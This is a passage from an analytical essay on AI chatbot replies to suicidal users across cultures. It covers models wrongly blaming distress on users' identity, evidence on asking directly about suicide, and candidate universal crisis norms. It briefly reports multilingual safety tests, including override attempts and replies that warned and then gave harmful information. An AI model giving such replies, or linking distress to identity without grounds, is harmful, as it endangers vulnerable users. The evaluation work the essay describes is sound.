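| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.8% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.6% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 14.4% |
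| MedGemma | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

*Share of replies to suicidal Reddit posts that blamed the writer's distress on their identity.*

Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemini did this most, so it isn't limited to one country's models. On the self-harm posts, 34% of Gemini's replies to immigrants attributed the writer's distress to being an immigrant. Yet across all six models, fewer than 3% of replies to immigrants with suicidal thoughts or self-harm suggested a service for immigrants, while 15% to 28% of replies to gay, lesbian, bisexual and trans writers suggested a service for them.

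Across all six models, 5.8% of replies to the lonely posts blamed a marginalized identity, compared with 1.9% of replies to the suicidal Reddit posts. The rate may be lower for the suicidal posts because a standard crisis reply leaves less room for speculation.

The smallest differences in the table may be noise, since the judge flagged up to 1.7% of replies even when the writer had given no identity. One of the researchers checked 25 flagged replies and found that 24 had been flagged correctly. The same researcher found no missed cases among 25 unflagged replies, but a sample that small could easily fail to reveal a miss rate of a few percent. The study also used mostly small models and tested them with single messages in English with an American setting.

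### Kind words about the wrong problem

In one post, the writer was struggling not to self-harm after surgery and was worried about the rent and a relationship. When the post began "I'm White", the model listed financial worries among the writer's troubles. When the post began "I'm an immigrant", the model wrote a nearly identical sentence but replaced the financial worries with the writer's immigration status, which the post never mentioned.

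Goel and colleagues call this compassionate othering, a term from research on medical students' stories about refugee patients. The students wrote sympathetically but saw the patients mainly through the hardships they assumed refugees had suffered. The sympathy makes the mistake hard to notice. The second reply might even score higher on a checklist that rewards empathy, because it seems to show a deeper understanding.

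The second reply also leaves out the rent. A chatbot could help someone look for emergency housing money, but it can't usefully help with an immigration problem that may not exist. An immigrant afraid of deportation might wonder why the chatbot had raised the subject.

The added explanation could still be right. Some people despair because of how others treat them, and may be relieved when someone recognizes this before they have to explain it. Goel and colleagues accept that discrimination contributes to distress, but they measured only whether the post supported the explanation and didn't ask users how such replies felt.

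### From a group to a person

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 people in a minority have serious suicidal thoughts in a given year, compared with 10 of every 1,000 in the majority, and that discrimination accounts for the whole difference. Ten of those 20 people would have had such thoughts even without discrimination. A chatbot that told all 20 that discrimination was behind their despair could therefore be wrong about half of them. Discrimination may also have made things worse for some of the ten who would have had suicidal thoughts anyway, but we can't tell which ones from the two rates.

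National averages can also mislead about individuals, as the sociologist William Robinson showed in 1950. In the 1930 US census, states with more immigrants had lower illiteracy, even though immigrants were more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country. This happened because immigrants tended to settle in states where more of the other residents could read. Similarly, a country can score high on a survey of family loyalty even if the people there who feel suicidal are disproportionately those whose families have failed them.

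A chatbot usually has no direct information about the user's group. It has the language of the message and perhaps a location, which are useful for choosing a hotline but much less reliable for inferring values. The Indian teenagers in Sehgal and colleagues' survey mostly preferred English. A Uyghur student may write to a chatbot in Chinese, and a Turkish nurse in Berlin may write in German about a marriage her relatives arranged. Someone who has broken with their community may look the same to a chatbot as someone who embraces it, and people who have broken with their community are among the least likely to have anyone else to ask.

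### Who speaks for a culture

Instead of guessing, a developer could ask someone to describe the culture, and governments are often willing to do so. The Chinese state presents the core socialist values, which its companion Measures protect, as the values of the nation. The twelve official values include patriotism, harmony and friendship, but they are little help in deciding what to tell a man who has lost his job.

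A government can reasonably decide which crisis line a chatbot must offer and what duties a company has. But what its citizens believe is a question of fact, and officials can be wrong about it or have an interest in one answer. Public agreement is good evidence of what people believe only where they can safely disagree. The legal scholars' criticism of the Measures and the phrase "political depression" both show that Chinese people do disagree about this subject when they can.

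Other representatives have similar limits. Religious leaders and parents' groups may speak mainly for older or more conventional members, and a small group of clinicians may know their country's hospitals better than its villages. The philosopher Linda Alcoff, whose work Goel and colleagues draw on, argued in 1991 that speaking for other people can reinforce their lack of power. But she thought it was sometimes justified, because silence can leave those people worse off. Developers need advisers to find translation mistakes and suggest explanations an outsider would miss. The advisers' description becomes a problem when the chatbot gives it more weight than what the user has just said.

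### Guessing and asking

Psychiatrists already have a procedure for asking patients how they understand their illness, so they don't need to start with a theory about Somalis or Koreans. The American diagnostic manual DSM-5 includes the Cultural Formulation Interview, a set of 16 questions with a separate version for relatives and friends. It covers what patients think the problem is, what they believe caused it, who supports them, how they have coped so far, and what help they want now.

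Patients seem to like the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview. In *Patients’ and clinicians’ experiences of the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview* (Wallin, Dahlin and colleagues, 2020), 114 patients in Sweden rated it 8.3 out of 10 on average, though only half of those invited responded. The 15 clinicians in the study were less sure that it was practical. *Culture hidden in plain sight* (Deshmukh, Lakhani and Paralikar, 2026) analyzed the experiences of 128 clinicians in nine countries and found the same complaints about time in early and later studies. Many clinicians were also uncomfortable with the questions about identity. Others listened carefully when patients talked about money and family duties but didn't recognize these as cultural. The interview helps build rapport, but there is less evidence that it changes treatment, and satisfaction ratings can't show whether it prevents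 suicides.

A chatbot has more time than a clinician to ask questions, but asking still has drawbacks. The 13 workshop participants wanted a chatbot to store some of the most sensitive facts about them, yet only one had raised a breach of privacy as a concern beforehand. A stored profile could also cause the problem it was meant to solve. If it recorded that the user was an immigrant, every conversation would begin with the equivalent of the sentence that Goel and colleagues added. Jeon and colleagues suggest a more modest approach, in which users describe the constraint that matters without revealing their identity. For example, "I can't talk to my family about this" is more useful to a chatbot than the user's ethnicity and reveals much less.

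Someone in immediate danger can't be expected to answer 16 questions. Several researchers have called for a shorter version of the interview for emergencies, according to Deshmukh and colleagues. Goel and colleagues' second set of instructions, which they wrote with a clinician, shows how short a crisis reply might have to be. It limits the reply to about 150 words and rules out general advice. It has the model point to emergency services, a crisis line and a trusted person, then ask whether the user is safe right now and can contact one of them. Under these instructions, the models blamed the writer's identity in fewer than 1% of replies and mentioned it less overall. Because none of the original posts described trouble over identity, the test can't show whether the models would also have ignored someone in despair about a visa.

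The phrase "a trusted person" leaves the choice to the user. A chatbot could also ask whether there is anyone the user would not want involved. The man who lost his job would probably name his parents. Once he was out of immediate danger, the chatbot could ask what he thinks would happen if they found out. He might say that they would never forgive him, or that his father lost a factory job in the 1990s and would understand better than anyone.

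## Whether a universal baseline can be justified

A chatbot that asks the man what he expects of his parents avoids guessing at his culture, but it is still following a safety norm by asking. A universal baseline would be a short list of such norms that every chatbot must follow, whatever the country, language or developer, while the rest of the reply could vary. Anyone who proposes a baseline has to justify it to people who had no part in writing it, some of whom distrust the professionals who did.

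There are at least four grounds on which to try to justify a universal baseline: human rights, agreement among professionals, evidence that a practice protects people in different populations, and requirements that regulatory regimes share even though they give different reasons for them.

### Human rights

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept, so that AI doesn't impose one group's values on others. It proposes human rights as the best candidate. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) takes a similar view but treats respect for human rights as necessary but not sufficient. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) adds that China and countries in Africa and South America also recognize human rights to some extent, often under other names,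 such as constitutional rights.

The rights to life and health are the most relevant to suicide. China has ratified the UN covenant that contains the right to health but has only signed the one that contains the right to life, and the United States has done the reverse. Both covenants bind governments rather than companies.

Rights themselves also pose a problem. In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (1996) points out that "I have a right to life" means more than "it is wrong to kill me". A right gives its holder some control, including, in principle, the power to waive it. John Locke called certain rights inalienable to rule this out. If a chatbot appealed to a suicidal man's right to life, he could reply that the right is his to give up, and the chatbot would be in a weak position.

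Taylor also notes that the language of rights has Western roots, even though similar norms exist elsewhere. Critics such as Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, thought this language encouraged a dangerous individualism. And rights are very general. The right to health may support a duty to help a suicidal user, but a developer can't determine from it whether the chatbot should ask about a suicide plan or keep talking.

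### Agreement among professionals

Professionals have been much more specific. In a Delphi study, experts rate a list of statements over several rounds, usually seeing a summary of the group's answers between rounds, and the statements most of them endorse become the guidelines. *Cross-cultural generalizability of suicide first aid actions* (Jorm, Ross and Colucci, 2018) compared six such studies of how friends, relatives and other members of the public should help someone who is suicidal. Of the studies' eight panels, four were from Sri Lanka, Japan, India and the Philippines, two were from English-speaking countries, and two specialized in refugees and immigrants.

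All eight panels endorsed 18 actions, including taking every suicidal thought seriously, letting the person talk about why they want to die, and making sure a safety plan includes someone to contact at any hour. Advice for untrained helpers is a better model for a chatbot than advice for psychiatrists, because it doesn't involve diagnosing anyone.

None of these panels was from mainland China, but *Cultural adaptation of the mental health first aid guidelines* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2020) later surveyed 56 Chinese hotline operators, mental health professionals, patients and carers. The panel accepted all 141 statements from the guidelines for English-speaking countries and added 11 of its own.

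That result may be less convincing than it looks. The experts may agree because they learned from the same textbooks, which would make their agreement partly a product of the exports that critics object to. The studies also began with statements written for English-speaking countries, so experts could reject or add items but didn't start from their own traditions. The Chinese panel may also have endorsed items too readily, since more than 95% endorsed taking away the means of suicide without the person's permission and more than 96% endorsed asking for permission first. Only five of the panel's 56 members were patients or carers, and all but two had been to university.

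Hotline operators in Shanghai may agree with the advice because they have found that it works, so it would be unfair to dismiss them as merely repeating Western psychiatry. But their agreement is better evidence of what professionals in Chinese cities believe than of what a farmer in Gansu would want.

### Evidence of protection

People with different theories of suicide could accept the same practice if it saved lives in Lagos, Lima and Chengdu. Pesticide restrictions come close to meeting this standard, but replies to people in crisis don't, because hardly anyone has tested whether a particular kind of reply reduces deaths.

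Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over two years, and that a better reply would reduce this to three. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the usual formula for the number of people in each group gives

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0291) / 0.0001 ≈ 5,300.

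A hospital would struggle to recruit 10,600 high-risk patients, but OpenAI's estimates imply that far more people at risk use ChatGPT every week. Getting their consent and finding out who had died would be harder than finding enough of them.

Even good evidence couldn't justify a norm by itself. Locking up everyone who mentioned suicide might prevent some deaths, but most people would still reject it. Deciding which harms are worth accepting depends on values as well as evidence.

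### Overlap between regimes

The American philosopher John Rawls argued that people with incompatible religions or philosophies can support the same principles, each for their own reasons. He called this an overlapping consensus. Rawls was writing about citizens of a constitutional democracy, but Taylor applies the idea to whole civilizations, which could agree on norms of conduct while disagreeing about why they are right. A Catholic might forbid a chatbot to encourage suicide because life belongs to God, a Confucian because of what the death would do to the family, and a secular liberal because despair distorts people's choices.

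Courts in the United States and China have already held people criminally responsible for what their words did to a vulnerable partner, though for different offenses. In 2017 a Massachusetts court convicted a young woman of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend to kill himself. In 2023 a Beijing court convicted a man of abusing a family member after his girlfriend, whom he had verbally tormented, died by suicide.

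However, finding the same rule in two regimes doesn't prove that this kind of consensus exists. Rawls (1987), in *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, distinguishes such a consensus from a *modus vivendi*, an agreement that rests only on each side's interests and lasts only while circumstances suit them. Chinese regulators may want crisis rules partly to keep order, and OpenAI may want them partly to avoid lawsuits. If so, either could drop a rule when its interests changed.

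Governments can also agree on a bad rule. If every country required chatbots to report suicidal users to the police, their rules would match, but many users would be worse off.

*Thick and Thin*, by the political philosopher Michael Walzer (1994), offers a better way to use overlap. A thick morality is full of a particular society's history and culture, while a thin one consists of what people can argue about across borders. The thin morality is made up of "reiterated features" of thick moralities, as quoted in Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin*, and is not a separate foundation beneath them. Similarly, *Justice and Communitarian Identity Politics* (Kelly, 2018) describes Walzer's minimum standards as an overlap between conceptions of justice that each depend on a local consensus.

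On this view, comparing the Chinese Measures with California's statutes is only a start. It matters more whether people in each place could recognize a norm as one their own traditions already require. A norm against giving a desperate man the means to die would probably meet that test almost anywhere, but a norm of validating his feelings might not.

Since each of the four grounds has a different weakness, a norm is most secure when several of them support it.

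### Six candidate norms

Chinese and Western rules overlap most on what a chatbot must not say. They overlap less on what it should do.

| Candidate norm | Chinese rules | American and European law | Company policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not encourage suicide | Explicit for companion services | Explicit in Britain for services the law covers; implied in California | Explicit at OpenAI |
| Do not supply means | Implied by bans on harmful content | Britain, mainly to protect children; implied in California | Explicit at OpenAI |
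| Recognize plain statements of risk | Companion services | New York and California, for companion chatbots | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Ask directly | Not required | Not required | OpenAI allows questions about safety |
| Stay engaged | Comfort and assistance required; no explicit ban on ending the chat | Not required | OpenAI and Anthropic favor it; Google's stated approach was to stop |
| Give a working local contact | Provider alerts the user's own contact; no hotline required | Crisis line required in New York and California | OpenAI and Anthropic give local lines |

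The ban on encouraging suicide has the broadest support. Nobody could ethically run a trial in which a chatbot urged people to die, but the court cases and the research on imitation both support the ban. A critic of exported psychiatry would have little to object to, because the ban involves no diagnosis.

A chatbot can refuse to encourage suicide without condemning it, though the critic might suspect a hidden moral judgment in the baseline. Lu and colleagues note that some Confucian and Buddhist ideas treat giving up one's life as justified in certain circumstances. The panels from English-speaking countries thought a helper shouldn't discuss whether suicide is right or wrong, and panels elsewhere were less sure, so the baseline should leave that question out.

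The ban on supplying the means of suicide has the best evidence behind it, since removing dangerous products from people's reach has saved lives in very different countries. It also doesn't depend on a theory of distress. Its limits are harder to set, because a nurse, a novelist and a suicidal teenager might all ask about the same medicine. The baseline could forbid instructions for suicide in every case, and forbid other dangerous details when the conversation contains signs of risk. Developers would still face difficult decisions about what counts as a sign.

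Every later step depends on recognizing a plain statement of risk. All eight of Jorm and colleagues' panels agreed that a helper should know the warning signs and that the lack of a plan doesn't make someone safe. The main objection is that what counts as plain varies by language. A sentence that seems obvious in English may have no natural equivalent in Sinhala, whose speakers might express the same despair through an idiom that a developer has never seen. Local speakers would need to supply examples of such statements.

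Professionals strongly support staying engaged, but no trial supports it. Every panel wanted the helper to let the person talk about their feelings and their reasons for wanting to die. Summerfield and other critics would probably like this norm, since they accuse psychiatry of failing to listen to people's debts or grievances. But talking at length about feelings is more natural in some places than in others. The Japanese panel was less likely than several others to want the suicidal person to do most of the talking. The norm should therefore require the chatbot not to abandon the user, but let the user decide whether to talk about feelings, practical problems or nothing much.

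The Chinese Measures set a limit in the other direction, sensibly requiring a companion chatbot to stop when the user asks to leave. A chatbot can give the user a number to call, say that they can come back, and let them go.

The last of the six is a working local contact. The panels supported a contact available around the clock, such as a helpline, a professional or a family member. Referral to professional help was missing from the 18 shared actions, partly because the questionnaires didn't all ask about it and perhaps because some countries have so few professionals. A norm that accepts any working local contact suits the critics, who don't want every unhappy person sent to a psychiatrist, and it fits the Chinese rules better than one that required a hotline. A number that nobody answers can't help, though the evidence that any particular contact prevents suicide is limited.

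### Does asking about suicide make it more likely?

The remaining candidate, asking directly about suicide, has the most research behind it but also faces the most cultural resistance. Many people fear that the question could plant the idea. *Cross-sectional study of attitudes about suicide among psychiatrists in Shanghai* found that most of the psychiatrists surveyed believed that talking about suicide with someone would increase the risk. Some of the cancer-care professionals interviewed for *Practitioners’ perspective* had the same fear, so it isn't limited to China or to uneducated people.

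Research mostly contradicts the idea that asking people about suicide makes them more suicidal. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) pooled 18 studies in which researchers asked people about suicide or exposed them to material about it. Suicidal thoughts fell slightly, by 0.13 standard deviations, and the fall was nearly twice as large in adolescents as in adults. The odds of suicidal behavior were also lower (odds ratio 0.714). If 10 of every 100 people would otherwise have shown such behavior, that ratio implies about 7 would.

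Some of this improvement may have nothing to do with the questions, because people often join a study when they feel especially bad, and many would feel better a few weeks later anyway. Comparing people who were asked with people who weren't avoids this problem. *What's the harm in asking?* (Cappelli, Polihronis and Cloutier) pooled eight studies that made this comparison and found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts and behavior, self-injury or distress. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) also found no significant harm across 13 studies. These reviews probably include many of the same studies, so their findings aren't independent. Cappelli and colleagues also want more high-quality trials before drawing a firm conclusion.

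Asking children about suicide doesn't seem to increase suicidal thoughts either. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* describes a study of 192 children in Missouri, with an average age of ten, who answered questions about suicidal thoughts weekly or monthly for a year. Those who answered more often were no more likely to report such thoughts. About 79% of the children were White.

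*Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from China as well. The researchers sent questions three times a day to the phones of 83 patients with mood disorders in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The patients' suicidal thoughts became slightly less severe as the number of surveys increased. But all the patients were surveyed, so the study had no comparison group. It also excluded people who needed immediate intensive help. Staff quickly contacted anyone who gave a worrying answer, whereas a chatbot may ask the same question with no one available to follow up.

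Averages can also hide people who react badly. Four of the Chinese patients reported emotional distress, and two felt they were being monitored. In interviews for *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, some participants said repeated questions helped them put their suicidal thoughts in perspective, while others said the thoughts became more frequent or intense. One question during a crisis is a much smaller burden than dozens of surveys, but a companion app that asked a lonely user about suicide every night would go well beyond the evidence.

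Not asking also has a downside, because many people don't volunteer the information. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* found that a system that judged people's written answers performed significantly better when it also had their answers to an explicit question about suicide.

### How directly to ask

Asking someone about suicide can be safe but unwelcome. Chandrasiri, Fernando and colleagues (2021), in *Cultural adaptation of the mental health first aid guidelines*, put suicide first aid advice to 130 professionals and 18 patients and caregivers in Sri Lanka. Both groups rejected a statement that the helper should use the terms "suicide" or "died by suicide". The final guidelines also left out several statements on asking about suicide and exploring a plan.

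This is the best counterexample to a universal norm of asking directly, but it depends on very few people. In the first round, 14 of the 18 patients and caregivers (77.8%) thought the helper should ask about a plan, one vote short of the 80% needed. Only seven of them took part in the second round, where three objections could remove a statement. An earlier panel of 14 Sri Lankan professionals, who rated the statements in English, had endorsed both asking directly and using the word "suicide".

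The disagreement within Sri Lanka may therefore be as important as the one between Sri Lanka and the West. It could be between professionals and patients, or between people who work in English and people who work in Sinhala. Chandrasiri and colleagues attribute the patients' reluctance partly to the mistaken belief that asking is dangerous. That may be right, but someone could know the question is safe and still find it shaming. In *Women's awareness of perinatal mental health conditions*, a minority of the Indian women interviewed thought questions about suicide could cause distress, while others considered them important.

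Jorm and colleagues' results suggest a compromise. The 18 actions that all the panels endorsed don't include "ask directly", but five of them involve finding out about danger: whether the person has a plan, when they would act, whether they have obtained the means, whether they have been drinking or taking drugs, and whether they have attempted suicide before. The baseline could require a chatbot to find out whether the user is in danger without requiring it to use the word "suicide". "Are you thinking of ending your life?" is clear without that word, but a chatbot that used only a local euphemism might get an answer it couldn't interpret.

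A company's duty to alert someone creates a further difficulty. If a Chinese companion app asks a user about suicide and the user answers "yes, tonight", the app's own question has prompted the statement that triggers the alert. In the studies of asking about suicide, participants had agreed to take part and usually knew what would happen to their answers. A chatbot should likewise explain, before it asks, who might learn the answer. Some users will then say nothing, but asking without that explanation would mean getting users to confide by hiding the consequences.

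### What can vary

Illness framing doesn't belong in the baseline because Jorm and colleagues' expert panels disagreed about whether a helper should say that suicidal thoughts may be associated with a treatable disorder. The panels from India and Sri Lanka were more likely than those from English-speaking countries to want this, because it might give the person hope. A developer who removed illness language for Indian users and kept it for Australian users would be doing the opposite of what the panels tended to prefer.

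Jorm and colleagues suggest that a biomedical view of suicide is more common in English-speaking countries and Japan, which is hard to reconcile with this result. Perhaps Indian experts think that describing a treatable illness relieves shame, while Australian experts have heard complaints about medicalizing ordinary unhappiness. In both countries, the statement would be true of only some users. A chatbot could mention illness as a possibility once the user has described symptoms.

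Panels also differed on other advice. Those from India, Sri Lanka and the Philippines were more in favour of helping the person solve specific problems than those from English-speaking countries and Japan. According to *Development of Chinese mental health first aid guidelines for psychosis*, religious beliefs mattered more in the advice for Filipinos, and the Chinese experts stressed family and friends. A chatbot could offer any of this advice when the user's own words suggest it.

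Alerts to family should vary as well, but within a limit. Under the Sri Lankan guidelines, a helper who learns of a suicide plan should inform close relatives. The Chinese experts wanted the risk discussed only with relevant people, such as a guardian, a professional or the police. But all eight of the earlier panels agreed that a helper should respect the suicidal person and give them a say in who else finds out. That is a good candidate for a seventh norm. It rules out sending an alert without first talking to the user when there is time, but leaves open whether an alert should ever override the user's refusal.

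China's Measures don't require such a conversation, so a baseline that included this norm would go beyond what the regimes now share. But a baseline limited to what regulators already accept couldn't improve on any of the current regimes.

### Five hard cases

Some countries still punish attempted suicide, as Ghana did until 2023. A chatbot that asks about earlier attempts there may be recording a confession to a crime, and a referral to a hospital could lead to the police. All six norms can stay, but a "working contact" must be one that answers and that the user can safely call. The chatbot should warn the user about any legal danger it knows of, and the company should keep no more of the conversation than it needs. An automatic alert to the authorities would be indefensible as a universal norm, because in these countries it could lead to the prosecution of someone who asked for help. Jorm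 and colleagues note that refugees and immigrants sometimes distrust emergency services even where suicide is legal.

Relatives can be a source of danger in any country. Chandrasiri and colleagues report that family conflict and domestic violence raise the risk of suicide in Sri Lanka, yet their guidelines also tell helpers to inform close relatives. That can be good advice for the average household, but a chatbot that followed it could put a woman whose husband beats her in greater danger. The baseline protects her only if she can reject the suggested contact and get another. It should therefore define the contact as a person or service that the user is willing to reach, without presuming that a relative is the best choice.

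The man whose house local officials demolished has a different problem, because his chatbot may be unable to discuss the cause of his despair. It could still follow most of the baseline by recognizing the danger, asking about his safety and giving him a crisis line number, but staying engaged is harder. All the panels thought a suicidal person should be able to talk about their reasons for wanting to die, and a chatbot that changed the subject whenever he mentioned the officials would deny him that.

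At a minimum, a developer could have the chatbot let him tell his story and never suggest that his grievance is a symptom. Neither requires the chatbot to endorse his account or criticize the government. It could say that losing his home this way sounds devastating and that it can't discuss the officials' conduct, which would at least be honest. If a regulator forbade even that, the developer couldn't comply with both the law and the baseline. Calling the baseline universal would then mean judging that law to be wrong, and some governments would refuse to sign for that reason.

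Assisted dying raises a harder question about what the baseline is for. In Canada, where it has been legal since 2016, a woman with terminal cancer might ask a chatbot how to apply. If it replied only with a crisis line, it would be treating a lawful medical request as an emergency. Explaining how to apply and suggesting that she talk to her doctor would not give her the means to die, nor would it encourage her to, as long as the chatbot didn't press her either way. The chatbot should still ask whether she is safe now and whether pain, money or a lack of care is behind the request, since better help might change her mind.

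Diagnosis can't separate this case from a suicidal crisis, because the Netherlands also allows assisted dying for psychiatric suffering, though this is rare. A better distinction is whether the person is asking about a process in which others will check the request, or about how to die outside such a process. The baseline should therefore govern how the chatbot behaves, without declaring that every death must be prevented. A chatbot could then give Canadian and Chinese users different information about the law while following the same six norms with both.

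In the Jain practice of *sallekhana*, a person gradually gives up food as a religious vow, usually near the end of life. Jains distinguish it from suicide because the person is supposed to act without despair and with the approval of family and religious teachers. In 2015, India's Rajasthan High Court ruled that the practice amounted to suicide, but the Supreme Court suspended the ruling within weeks.

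This case exposes a weakness in any overlapping consensus. Jains and the Rajasthan judges could all agree that nobody should encourage suicide and still disagree about whether this is suicide, because even a minimal norm relies on a word that carries moral assumptions they may not share.

A chatbot doesn't have to settle the dispute. If a user says that she has stopped eating and expects to die, it should recognize the danger and ask what has happened, whether she is ill, whether anyone is pressuring her and whether she could stop if she wanted to. An 88-year-old who has discussed her vow with her family and doctor would give very different answers from a 19-year-old who took it up after a breakup. The chatbot can discuss the vow's religious meaning with either of them, but it shouldn't encourage the fast or give instructions. Some Jains may find the questions intrusive, but failing to recognize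 that the 19-year-old is in danger would be worse.

### Who could set and test a baseline

No existing body is an obvious choice to write the list. WHO already publishes advice on suicide and has members in nearly every region, but the United States left it in January 2026. A group of American companies would have the expertise but little claim to speak for anyone else. The Delphi studies offer a reasonable method if the organizers start with statements collected in several languages and include many more people who have been suicidal. Patients and caregivers made up about 12% of the Sri Lankan participants and 9% of the Chinese ones, and the Sri Lankan results show that they may disagree with the professionals.

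Testing has a better precedent. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, Britain and the European Union tested two models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Cantonese, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, had another model grade the replies, and then had people from the participating countries check the grades.

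The exercise covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. It didn't cover mental health, and neither China nor the United States took part. Its results can't show how a chatbot would treat a suicidal user in Nairobi, but they do show what could go wrong when testing for that.

Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English, except on privacy, where they were weaker in English. A common failure was a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. The model that graded the replies often missed this. A crisis reply could fail in the same way by giving a hotline number and then agreeing with the user that his family would be better off without him.

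The grading model's judgments differed from human reviewers' on about 18.9% of the Japanese replies and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. That error rate is too high for measuring a rare failure. Suppose 50 of 1,000 Mandarin crisis replies were dangerous, and the model misclassified 10.6% of both the dangerous and the safe replies. It would flag about 45 dangerous replies and 101 safe ones, so the failure rate would appear to be nearly 15% instead of 5%. People would have to review the flagged replies and a good sample of the rest.

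Translation also caused problems. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese replies by the law for immigrants from Hong Kong in Canada, and found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poetry no longer tested anything because his copyright had expired in Canada. A question about assisted dying would have a similar problem, since a correct answer in Toronto would be wrong in Shanghai. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally. For suicide, it would be better still to have local speakers write the prompts from scratch, including the indirect phrases people use.

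A crisis version should also repeat each conversation, because the joint exercise ran most tests only once, and a model that handles a suicidal message well nine times in ten is still dangerous. Testers should cover the apps people use as well as the underlying models, and report results on the baseline separately from local preferences. For example, a chatbot that gave a Kenyan user instructions for suicide would fail the baseline, but whether it should mention prayer is a choice that Kenyans could argue about.

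China's participation in testing would matter more than its signature on a statement of principles. Chinese testers could write Mandarin prompts and judge the replies of American models, while reviewers elsewhere test DeepSeek and Qwen in their own languages. Both sides might refuse to include cases in which users blame the state for their despair. The testers could still begin with less political cases and publish which ones they left out.

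Someone would also have to call the crisis lines that models give out to confirm that they still work. A line can close a month after a model passes every test, so the list of contacts needs checking far more often than the norms do.
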